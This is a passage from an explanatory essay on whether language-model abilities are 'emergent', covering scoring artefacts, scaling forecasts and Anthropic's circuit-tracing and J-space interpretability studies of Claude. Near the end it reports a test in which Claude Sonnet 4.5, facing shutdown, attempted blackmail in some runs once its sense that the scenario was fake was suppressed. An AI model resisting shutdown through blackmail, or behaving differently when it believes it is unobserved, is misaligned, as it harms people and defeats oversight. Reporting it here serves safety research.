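| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.107 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.5 | 60 |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 0.11 to the exact-match rate, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, half as large a step, adds 0.49. If researchers counted wrong tokens instead, the errors would fall in proportion to the per-token error rate, with no sudden improvement at the end.

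A test with few questions exaggerates the effect. On a 100-question test, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 will score zero about nine times out of ten, and researchers will record the ability as absent.

The same arithmetic connects the jumps to the scaling laws. If the loss per token is ℓ, the model gives the right token a probability of e^(−ℓ), so it gets all *n* tokens of an answer right with probability e^(−*n*ℓ). In the table, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22 to 0.05. The exact-match rate stays near zero until the loss falls to about 1/*n*, where the rate is 37%, so the rise should come later for longer answers.

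In a much-cited result on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If each answer consisted of three independent digits, all of which had to be right, these scores would correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%, which looks much more like steady progress. There was also no model between 13 and 175 billion weights, so the scores cannot show how suddenly the improvement came.

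Multiple-choice tests distort progress in another way, because a model gets the point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, raising the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, would only fall from 0.26 to 0.24. This scoring effect explains a jump across a whole test only if the right option becomes the most probable one on many questions at about the same model size. Otherwise the average score would still rise gradually.

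### The tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When the researchers rescored the same answers by how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under exact-match scoring. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

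For models they could not query, the researchers used the published BIG-Bench results. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring methods showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so if the models had changed abruptly, jumps should have appeared under other methods too. For LaMDA, whose outputs were available, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score.

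They also deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. In one experiment, networks compressed and rebuilt pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild pictures seemed to appear suddenly.

These experiments prove that the way a model is scored can create a jump, but not that scoring created every reported jump. The paper explicitly allows that some emergent abilities may be real. Schaeffer was less guarded in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), where he said, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

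### What the argument leaves standing

Someone who asks for a sum needs every digit to be right. The model in the table is useless for this at a per-token accuracy of 0.5 and right more often than not at 0.95. That is a real change for the user, even if per-token accuracy rises smoothly. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, since updated with work from 2026, that a partial-credit score can also reward the wrong thing. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 may need only one token corrected, but its answer is off by 7,000.

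So the argument weakens the claim that the jumps are unpredictable more than the claim that they are sharp. If per-token accuracy on a task improves smoothly, researchers could measure it in small models, extrapolate it and calculate when larger models will start to get whole answers right. It is far from certain that accuracy does improve smoothly, because the scaling laws describe average loss on ordinary text, not accuracy on arithmetic. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even in small models whose scores had not, but they could not use it to predict at what size the scores would rise.

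The assumption that token errors are independent also matters. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that it is false but found that the formula matched the data well enough. At the opposite extreme, a model would either carry digits correctly and get every token right, or fail to carry them and get every token wrong. The exact-match rate would then equal the per-token accuracy, so any jump would have to come from the models rather than the scoring.

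Berti and colleagues also object to how the "mirage" paper counts emergent abilities. It treats a curve as possibly emergent only if its emergence score, the total change divided by the typical change from one model to the next, exceeds 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. Berti and colleagues also list four tasks as exceptions to the paper's thesis, because Wei and colleagues saw sharp rises on them even with partial credit. One of the four, French–English translation, is a weaker example than it looks because it was scored with BLEU, which is based on matching sequences of words. Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix that BLEU is itself a sharp measure. It can give zero to a perfect three-word translation, because the translation has no four-word sequence to match.

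### Plotting abilities against training loss

Size is a crude measure of how much a model has learned, because two models of the same size can differ greatly if one has trained on more or better text. Berti and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Du and colleagues, for this reason, compared models by their training loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU, on a Chinese exam, and on school mathematics problems in two languages, every model stayed near chance until its loss fell below a certain value and then improved quickly. The jump remained on MMLU and the Chinese exam when Du and colleagues used the Brier score and another continuous measure.

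A model's loss does not always predict its abilities, as a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues, also in the survey, shows. They continued training a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to improve its Basque. One version saw only Basque text, while the other also saw 20% English. The two became almost equally good at predicting Basque, but the version with English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the version without it never made a similar gain. Within its first 2,000 steps, the version without English had almost entirely lost the ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Including English in only the first tenth of training was enough to prevent this. The loss on Basque text did not reveal this problem because it did not measure the skill that the tests required.

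### Differences between training runs

Most graphs of emergence show one training run at each model size. Training starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order, so a second run could turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined this by training small transformers on addition 200 times at each size. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

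At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs increased gradually as the models grew. A graph of one run per size can therefore look smooth or sudden by chance. It shows a jump when the run at one size was in the failing group and the run at the next size was in the successful one.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure based on each answer's worst token, so exact-match scoring had not produced them. They also found a real threshold for the longer sums. No single-layer model could do them, however wide it was, and successful runs first appeared at three layers. Most runs succeeded only at a size larger than this minimum, so a graph of single runs would have shown the threshold in the wrong place.

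They then tested real language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They replaced the final attention layer and output layer with random weights and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs per mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, some of the smaller models scored near 0%, worse than guessing, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. Others scored 25% or more. The larger models all scored at least roughly as well as guessing. A continuous measure again showed separate groups, whereas the loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster.

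This supports a middle position, that a given model may really have or lack a skill while the chance of getting a model with the skill rises smoothly as models grow. It is unclear how far this applies to the largest models, because nobody is likely to train one from scratch 80 times, and restarting the top of a finished model only approximates doing so.

### Abrupt changes that can be predicted

Work from 2025 and 2026 separates suddenness from unpredictability more clearly, though it has not settled the dispute. Gu and colleagues (2025), in a study that Berti and colleagues summarise, trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies. The models learned the biographies only when these exceeded a critical share of the mixture. Below that share, they memorised almost none, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The loss also changed abruptly, so an all-or-nothing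 score cannot explain the jump.

Gu and colleagues explained the threshold by assuming that a model has limited capacity, which training devotes to whatever lowers the loss most. A small model uses its capacity on material that lowers the loss more than a rare fact would, while a larger model can learn that material and still have capacity for the rare fact. They derived a formula for how often a fact must occur before a model of a given size learns it. The required frequency falls as a power of the number of weights. They confirmed the formula on facts from Wikipedia in several families of open models. These jumps occur in the models themselves, and researchers can predict roughly where they will occur.

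*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and takes them as a sign of real reorganisation. By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two public leaderboards with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and Berti and colleagues report that none of the twelve tests showed a sharp transition. That result is weak evidence about any single model family, because if abilities appear at different sizes in different families, pooling thousands of models will make sudden jumps look gradual.

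Averaging over questions can mislead in the opposite direction. According to the survey, Wu and Lo (2024) report that as models grow, they first get worse at hard questions and then better, while on easy questions they improve, get worse and improve again. These trends offset each other, so the total score stays flat until both turn upwards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether a supposed jump still appears when the scoring method changes, when easy and hard questions are separated, and when the prompt changes, and whether a new internal mechanism accompanies it. Few of the reported abilities have passed all these checks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

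### Attempts at forecasting

Researchers have tried several ways of predicting a large model's abilities before training it, and the survey by Berti and colleagues describes the main ones. One is to measure small models more finely. Hu and colleagues (2023) had models attempt the same problems repeatedly until they succeeded, which reveals success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. This let them fit a curve to the tiny early gains. However, their largest model had only 2.4 billion weights.

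Chen and colleagues (2024) first predict the loss from the planned amount of computation, then predict the test scores from the loss. Their forecasts were off by about 5% for a model with 7 billion weights and 10% for one with 13 billion. The Basque experiment shows how the second step can go wrong.

Snell and colleagues (2024) give small models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. They use the size of this shift to estimate when larger models will have the ability without the extra training. The method works up to about four times the scale of the models used to make the forecast. GPT-3's largest model had more than thirteen times as many weights as the one with 13 billion, so even this method could not have predicted its addition results from those of the smaller models.

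OpenAI reported in 2023 that it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. It did not disclose the method and acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Schaeffer and other colleagues later identified one reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. The score depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one, and these don't follow directly from the overall loss.

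All these methods start with a task that someone has already chosen and can score. They can make a known ability less surprising, but they do not identify abilities that nobody has thought to test.

### Is a jump in scores emergence at all?

The survey's definitions begin with George Henry Lewes, who coined the term in 1877 while writing about stages of evolution. They continue through Anderson and Hopfield to Wei and colleagues, whose definition is the most common in research on language models. Popular usage is looser and covers anything a model learns from predicting text without being specifically trained to do it. Berti and colleagues think these definitions differ mostly in whether people should look at a graph of scores or inside the network.

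*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that people should look inside language models for evidence of emergence. It reserves the word "emergence" for the coarse-grained kind, in which a few higher-level variables are enough to predict what a system will do. This kind of emergence can be gradual, and a sudden improvement isn't enough to establish it. A program that lacks only one loop will fail every test and then pass them all when a programmer adds the loop, but nobody would call that emergence.

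They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

- Adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
- The system passes through a critical point, as water does when it freezes, and needs a new description afterwards.
- The system forms compressed representations and uses them.
- It finds a small set of building blocks from which it can assemble the patterns in its data.
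- What it acquires on one task serves it on different ones.

They also demand more evidence from trained systems than from physical ones. The molecules of a gas all follow the same simple rules, so any complicated pattern they form is new. Training, by contrast, adjusts every weight separately to fit an enormous body of human writing. A trained network may therefore succeed because it has stored many particular solutions, with no simple organisation behind them, and test scores cannot show whether this is the case.

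Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT as one possible example of emergence. Other researchers trained this transformer only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it appeared to develop an internal model of the board. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious because a later study described this model as a large "bag of heuristics", and because they see only weak evidence that the network relies on it. They conclude that the case for emergent abilities in language models is incomplete throughout.

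Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard and point to a more recent candidate. Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how language models continue abstract patterns, such as one in which the first and third words match. Attention heads in the early layers replace the words with variables, heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of variables, and heads in the later layers turn the result back into a word. A simple decoder identified the variable more than 98% of the time with words it had not seen. The researchers also tested this account by disabling components. They found the same arrangement in three model families with 2 to 72 billion weights, whereas four older GPT-2 models, with up to 1.5 billion, lacked reliable heads for the first step and did badly at the task. The larger models therefore have an ability that the smaller ones lack, and it has a simple internal description.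 However, the GPT-2 models also had different training data, so size may not be the whole reason for the difference.

Even a clear case of this kind would not establish "emergent intelligence", the central phrase in Hargadon's term. Krakauer and colleagues reserve it for systems that solve a broad range of problems by adapting a few compact ideas, as a physicist does when applying the inverse square law from gravity to electricity and sound. A calculator contains many efficient procedures but can't turn one into another, so it is capable but not intelligent. On their view, language models have at best shown emergent capability. To show emergent intelligence, researchers would have to find a model reusing the same few internal concepts, with small modifications, across very different problems. The requirement that intelligence be economical in this way is open to dispute, since other people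 judge intelligence by what a system can do.

### Havlík's argument from the parts

The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the disputes over scores and thresholds miss the main point. He argues that although each neuron does only simple arithmetic, nobody can derive analytically from the neurons' behaviour which abilities the whole network will have. The ability to recognise cats, for example, belongs to no single neuron or layer. He concludes that such abilities are emergent in the same sense as complex phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology.

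Havlík's explanation rests largely on nonlinearity. If every layer only multiplied and added, all the layers could be merged into one, and the network could not learn complicated patterns. Nonlinear functions between the layers prevent this. They also make training extremely sensitive to small changes. He cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had the same effect as choosing new values for all of them. He compares this to the weather, which follows fixed laws even though small differences grow. He accepts that a trained network is deterministic unless someone adds randomness.

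The modular addition network is a problem for this argument. It was nonlinear, and different random starts led to different frequencies, but researchers still worked out a short formula for its answers from its weights. An ability can therefore be derivable even when the network is nonlinear and its training is sensitive to the random start. This sensitivity affects which network training produces, which is a separate matter from whether anyone can explain that network once it exists. It also affects some measures more than others. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, different starts split the models into groups on MMLU but made little difference to the loss on ordinary text.

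Havlík could reply that modular addition is too simple to represent language. To support his stronger claim, he would then need a reason to believe that a particular ability has no shorter derivation, such as a proof or at least a long record of serious failed attempts to find one. The lack of a known shorter derivation is weak evidence while most abilities remain unexamined. Krakauer and colleagues, by contrast, need someone to identify the higher-level variables behind a given ability, show that changing them inside the network changes the behaviour as expected, and use them to predict answers to new questions without going back to the weights. For the ability to also count as scale emergence, these variables would have to be missing or unused in smaller models.

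A successful explanation would thus strengthen the case for emergence on one account and weaken it on the other. People who cite "emergent abilities" as proof that a model is inexplicable would need a form of Havlík's account that his argument does not establish.

### Design, prediction and understanding

Nobody designed the methods behind these abilities. Developers did not write a procedure for three-digit addition into GPT-3, and the tasks that Wei and colleagues collected were not explicit goals of the initial training on text. But people did choose the text. Krakauer and colleagues raise the possibility that language works like a programming language, so that training on enough of it would indirectly program a model. It is less surprising that a model acquires a skill when its training text already contains much of that skill.

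In 2022, researchers could forecast a language model's average loss but not the size at which it would pass the Word in Context test. They can now forecast some scores over a limited range, and Gu and colleagues can predict which facts a model of a given size is likely to learn. An ability that surprised people in 2022 may still have been predictable, because part of the surprise came from coarse scores and large gaps in size between the models.

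A graph of scores doesn't show how a model gets its answers. Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities, and Berti and colleagues report that researchers have not yet tested most of them for an internal mechanism. The three-step account of abstract patterns shows that researchers can sometimes find one, even in models with tens of billions of weights.

Researchers can predict some of what these models do from descriptions far simpler than the weights. A scaling law predicts the average loss from a few numbers, and the loss often predicts test scores. These descriptions predict how well a model will perform but don't explain how it works, and the two Basque models show that they can fail when two training recipes differ in a way the loss does not reflect. To predict which answer a model will give to a new question, and explain why, researchers need a description of the model's internal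 steps.

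## Tracing how Claude produces an answer

In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published two papers on the internal steps of a model it was then selling. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024 that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers had all of Haiku's weights, so it was a black box to them only in the sense that they could not interpret the weights.

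### A more readable stand-in

Haiku is a transformer, like the modular addition network, but with many layers of attention heads and neurons. Each layer reads from a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. They probably do so because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over several of them.

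Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate Haiku's layers of neurons. They built on the transcoders that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored in 2024, which imitate one layer of neurons with a wider layer in which few units are active at a time. The units of the new network are its features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitation of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises a total of two terms, summed over the layers:

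(stand-in's output − neurons' output)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second keeps the number of active features small, and λ sets the trade-off between them. Haiku's stand-in had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active, so one that responds to mentions of Texas is labeled "Texas".

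With the stand-in trained, the researchers trace a single prompt as follows:

1. They run the prompt through Haiku and note which features are active at each token. They also record the attention pattern, meaning how much each position draws on the others, and hold it fixed.
2. At each layer they compare the stand-in's output with the real neurons' output and add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret.
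3. They calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers each later feature and the scores of the possible next tokens. The result is an **attribution graph**, with features as its nodes and influences as its arrows.
4. They delete the least influential nodes and arrows, and group features with similar roles by hand.
5. They change the activity of some of these features in Haiku itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

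One feature's influence on another is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature with activity 3 connects to a "say Austin" feature with strength 0.4, and a "say a capital" feature with activity 2 connects to it with strength 0.5. An error node contributes −0.2. "Say Austin" then receives 1.2 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 2.0. Without the Texas feature it would receive 0.8, so the graph predicts that suppressing Texas will make the answer "Austin" less likely.

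The fifth step is essential because the graph describes the stand-in, which might reach the same outputs as Haiku by a different mechanism. The corrections in step 2 make the stand-in's output on the prompt match Haiku's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. Some effects of an intervention inside the network are also built into the procedure, so Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in Haiku's actual answers. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

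### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have done this in two steps, by way of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. The graph contained both kinds of route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". There were also direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

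Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku. This weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, Haiku gave an answer that was not a capital.

Next they replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found the corresponding features for California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Other replacements also worked, although features that did not stand for a US state sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

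Only someone who knew about the intermediate step would expect Haiku to answer "Sacramento" to a question about Dallas, whereas predicting "Austin" requires no theory of Haiku because any competent model should get it right. Byrnes had estimated that explaining such an answer might take decades. Fifteen months later, Lindsey and colleagues had a fairly satisfying explanation of "Austin", although it covers a single prompt and is simplified even for that one.

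### Adding 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59, Haiku used two routes in parallel. One route estimated the size of the answer. Features that responded to numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. The other route worked out the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activated one for sums ending in 5. Together the two routes produced 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

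The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs this intermediate step. A feature adds one contribution from each of the two numbers and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature responded to every pair that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions also make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both pass the threshold, at least one of the other two must pass it as well, so the feature would also respond to a pair that adds up to 4 or 6. The network therefore has to detect particular combinations first and then connect them to the sum.

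Interventions supported the division into two routes. Suppressing the features for either last digit shut down the last-digit route but left the estimate of 92 mostly intact. Without the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Without the features for the final 9, adding 6 to 6 would have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

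Haiku described a different method. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in schools. The graph for the addition question in this conversation contained the same features and the same two routes as before. Haiku was right that 6 + 9 plays a part, but it described the tens as depending on a carried 1, whereas the traced estimate of size hardly depended on the last digits.

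Lindsey and colleagues attribute the gap to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through the corrections that training made to its weights, so its explanations need not match how it adds. Anything Grok told Hargadon about its own workings would need the same kind of check.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one academic citation, Haiku had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, Haiku gave the year as 1998. Haiku also used the feature for 6 and 9 to complete a table of astronomical observations, in which a measurement began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so it had to end at minute 45.

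This method is less uniform than the trigonometric one in the small network. Ameisen and colleagues describe it as a graph of heuristics. But they note that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition in other language models and found representations that fit a version of the Clock. The features may show coarser and finer versions of the same thing.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyming word only on reaching the end of the line, because a language model writes one token at a time.

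Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made Haiku write a different line, ending in "habit". The earlier words in the line also changed, because the features for the planned word "rabbit" had been activating features for comparisons, which favoured the word "like". Adding a feature for "green" made the line end in "green". The same intervention at any other token had no effect.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added either "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. The new endings did not always rhyme. After a line ending in "light", for example, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the stand-in lacked the relevant features or because Haiku did not always plan.

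### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Part of the problem is that the stand-in is inaccurate. Its normalised reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also tested a stand-in for a smaller, 18-layer model without adding the errors back. That stand-in chose the same next token as the original model on half of the test texts, which left out the easiest predictions. The errors can hide the whole explanation. When someone asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and it refused, almost all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

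The graphs take the attention pattern as given and do not explain it. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced Haiku's answer "B" to features on option B but did not show how Haiku had picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs were essentially useless in many cases like this.

Inactive features can matter too. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, researchers have to know why those features were inactive, but a graph normally includes only active ones. Lindsey and colleagues found the suppression mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin".

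The graphs may also make the model look simpler than it is. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a version of the stand-in that imitated each layer separately showed seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced this chain with features in the first layer. Its graphs are easier to read, with an average path of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, but Haiku might use the longer chain. When the researchers made the same change in the stand-in and in the original model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged after that. The researchers also usually altered whole groups of features at once and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. Their tests therefore support the broad outline of a route better than its details.

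### Replications by other groups

Other researchers have taken up the method, as in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*. People from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. The software in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* lets anyone draw attribution graphs for a model that has a ready-made stand-in, then test them by intervening in the model.

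This work shows that people outside Anthropic can use the method, though Anthropic staff took part in some of it. The findings about Haiku can't be directly checked this way, because Anthropic keeps Haiku's weights private. For outsiders, Haiku is therefore a black box in the first sense as well, and they have to rely on the company's account of its own product.

### The J-space

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, and a trained person needs an hour or two to understand it broadly. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something more general in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they identified a small part of a model's internal activity that represents words it could say, whether or not it goes on to say them.

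They began by asking how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t* would affect the final layer at that token or a later one, *t*′. They averaged the answer over many positions and a thousand texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, *t*′) / ∂h(ℓ, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h* is the residual stream, and the fraction is a table of slopes, each like the gradient of the one-weight network. Multiplying J(ℓ) by the matrix that turns the final layer into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity in a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token at some point. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for such a table.

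Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. Suppose that in three texts, a push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The average is 1.0, so the direction represents a general tendency to output "spider". A push in another direction might change the score by 3, −2 and −1. These changes average to zero, so the lens would not detect the effect.

At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are active above chance. The **J-space** is the set of states a model can reach by combining that few directions, each with a positive weight. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Its contents are meaningful only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

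### Swapping the unspoken word

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the J-lens detected it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" and "ant" parts of the activity and left the rest alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

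Swapping the animals worked in earlier layers, where swapping the answers directly did not. The model therefore seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number, which suggests that the animal swap didn't work just because the "spider" direction contained some of the answer "8".

The researchers also tested whether other ways of representing the same concept would work as well. They measured the activity associated with a concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They did this in two experiments, one where the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and named it, and another where it answered two-step questions.

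| | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the concept's variance inside the J-space | 6–7% | about 10–15% |
| Success when swapping the J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Success when swapping only the part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping only the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The same, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first experiment counted as a success if the new item reached the model's five most likely answers, and the second if the new answer ranked first. The first result is less surprising, because the lens is designed to find directions that affect the model's output. The second is stronger evidence, since the intermediate word never appears in the answer. In both experiments, a small part of the activity produced most of the effect, and the rest had almost no effect when it could not act through that part.

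The model can use the same content to answer different questions. One swap of "France" for "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But similar swaps across 16 kinds of question succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked well for countries and badly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that the lens may not capture how the model represents them there.

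Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage with the same swap in place, it still wrote in Spanish.

They also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. The model remained almost as good at judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero when they did this over the widest range of layers. Anthropic wrote in its summary for general readers that Claude without its J-space "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The detailed results are more mixed, since the model also became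 much worse at translation and summarising, while its school mathematics declined considerably less when it could write out its steps.

The J-space can also hold judgements that do not appear in the model's answer. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. As it read, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space. When the directions for such words were removed, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none.

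### What the study does not claim

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the J-space serves some of the same functions. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. They also do not claim that the J-space reproduces the brain's architecture, since a transformer has no obviously separate processors, and information passes through its layers once instead of circulating.

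The researchers call the J-lens approximate and incomplete. It can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it might miss relevant activity in the early layers. They also do not claim that all of a model's strategic reasoning passes through the J-space, so finding nothing suspicious there would not show that the model is safe.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces outside experts the company invited to respond, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory. Their response, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), explains that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey while the paper was still changing, partly in response to them. This exchange was closer to peer review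 than to replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* does reproduce a small example on an open model, and concludes that the findings demonstrate neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.

### How much of Claude this explains

Nobody at Anthropic designed the two routes for addition or told Haiku to choose its rhymes early. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the company's post on the 2025 papers, says the strategies that models learn arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Neuronpedia's overview compares models to living things, whose mechanisms "emerge without being intentionally programmed". "Emerge" there means that nobody designed the mechanisms. It clearly doesn't mean that they are impossible to explain, since the overview goes on to present tools for explaining them.

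The researchers did not foresee the planning in poems, and they say many of their other findings surprised them. But they made one prediction from the J-space before testing it. If a model reasons using representations of what it might say, changing what it would say on reflection should also change what it does when nobody asks it to reflect. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained only its replies, teaching it to answer with ethical principles that applied to the task. Its behaviour on uninterrupted tasks improved measurably, and removing the new ethical concepts from its J-space largely reversed the improvement.

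People can therefore read some of Claude's computations, which contradicts the claim that nobody can explain what a large network does. Hargadon's more cautious statement mostly holds, because Anthropic says in the same post that it does not understand how models do most of the things they do.

Where the explanations work, they are also far simpler than the weights. Someone who knows that "spider" is active, and that the question is about the number of legs, can predict both the original answer and the effect of swapping in "ant". This is evidence of coarse-grained emergence, and it meets much of what Krakauer and colleagues ask for. The researchers identified higher-level variables, changed them inside the network and found that it uses the same variable in different tasks. This kind of emergence therefore counts against the black-box claim. For the questions where such explanations work,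 it also counts against Gyges's prediction that explanation may become impossible.

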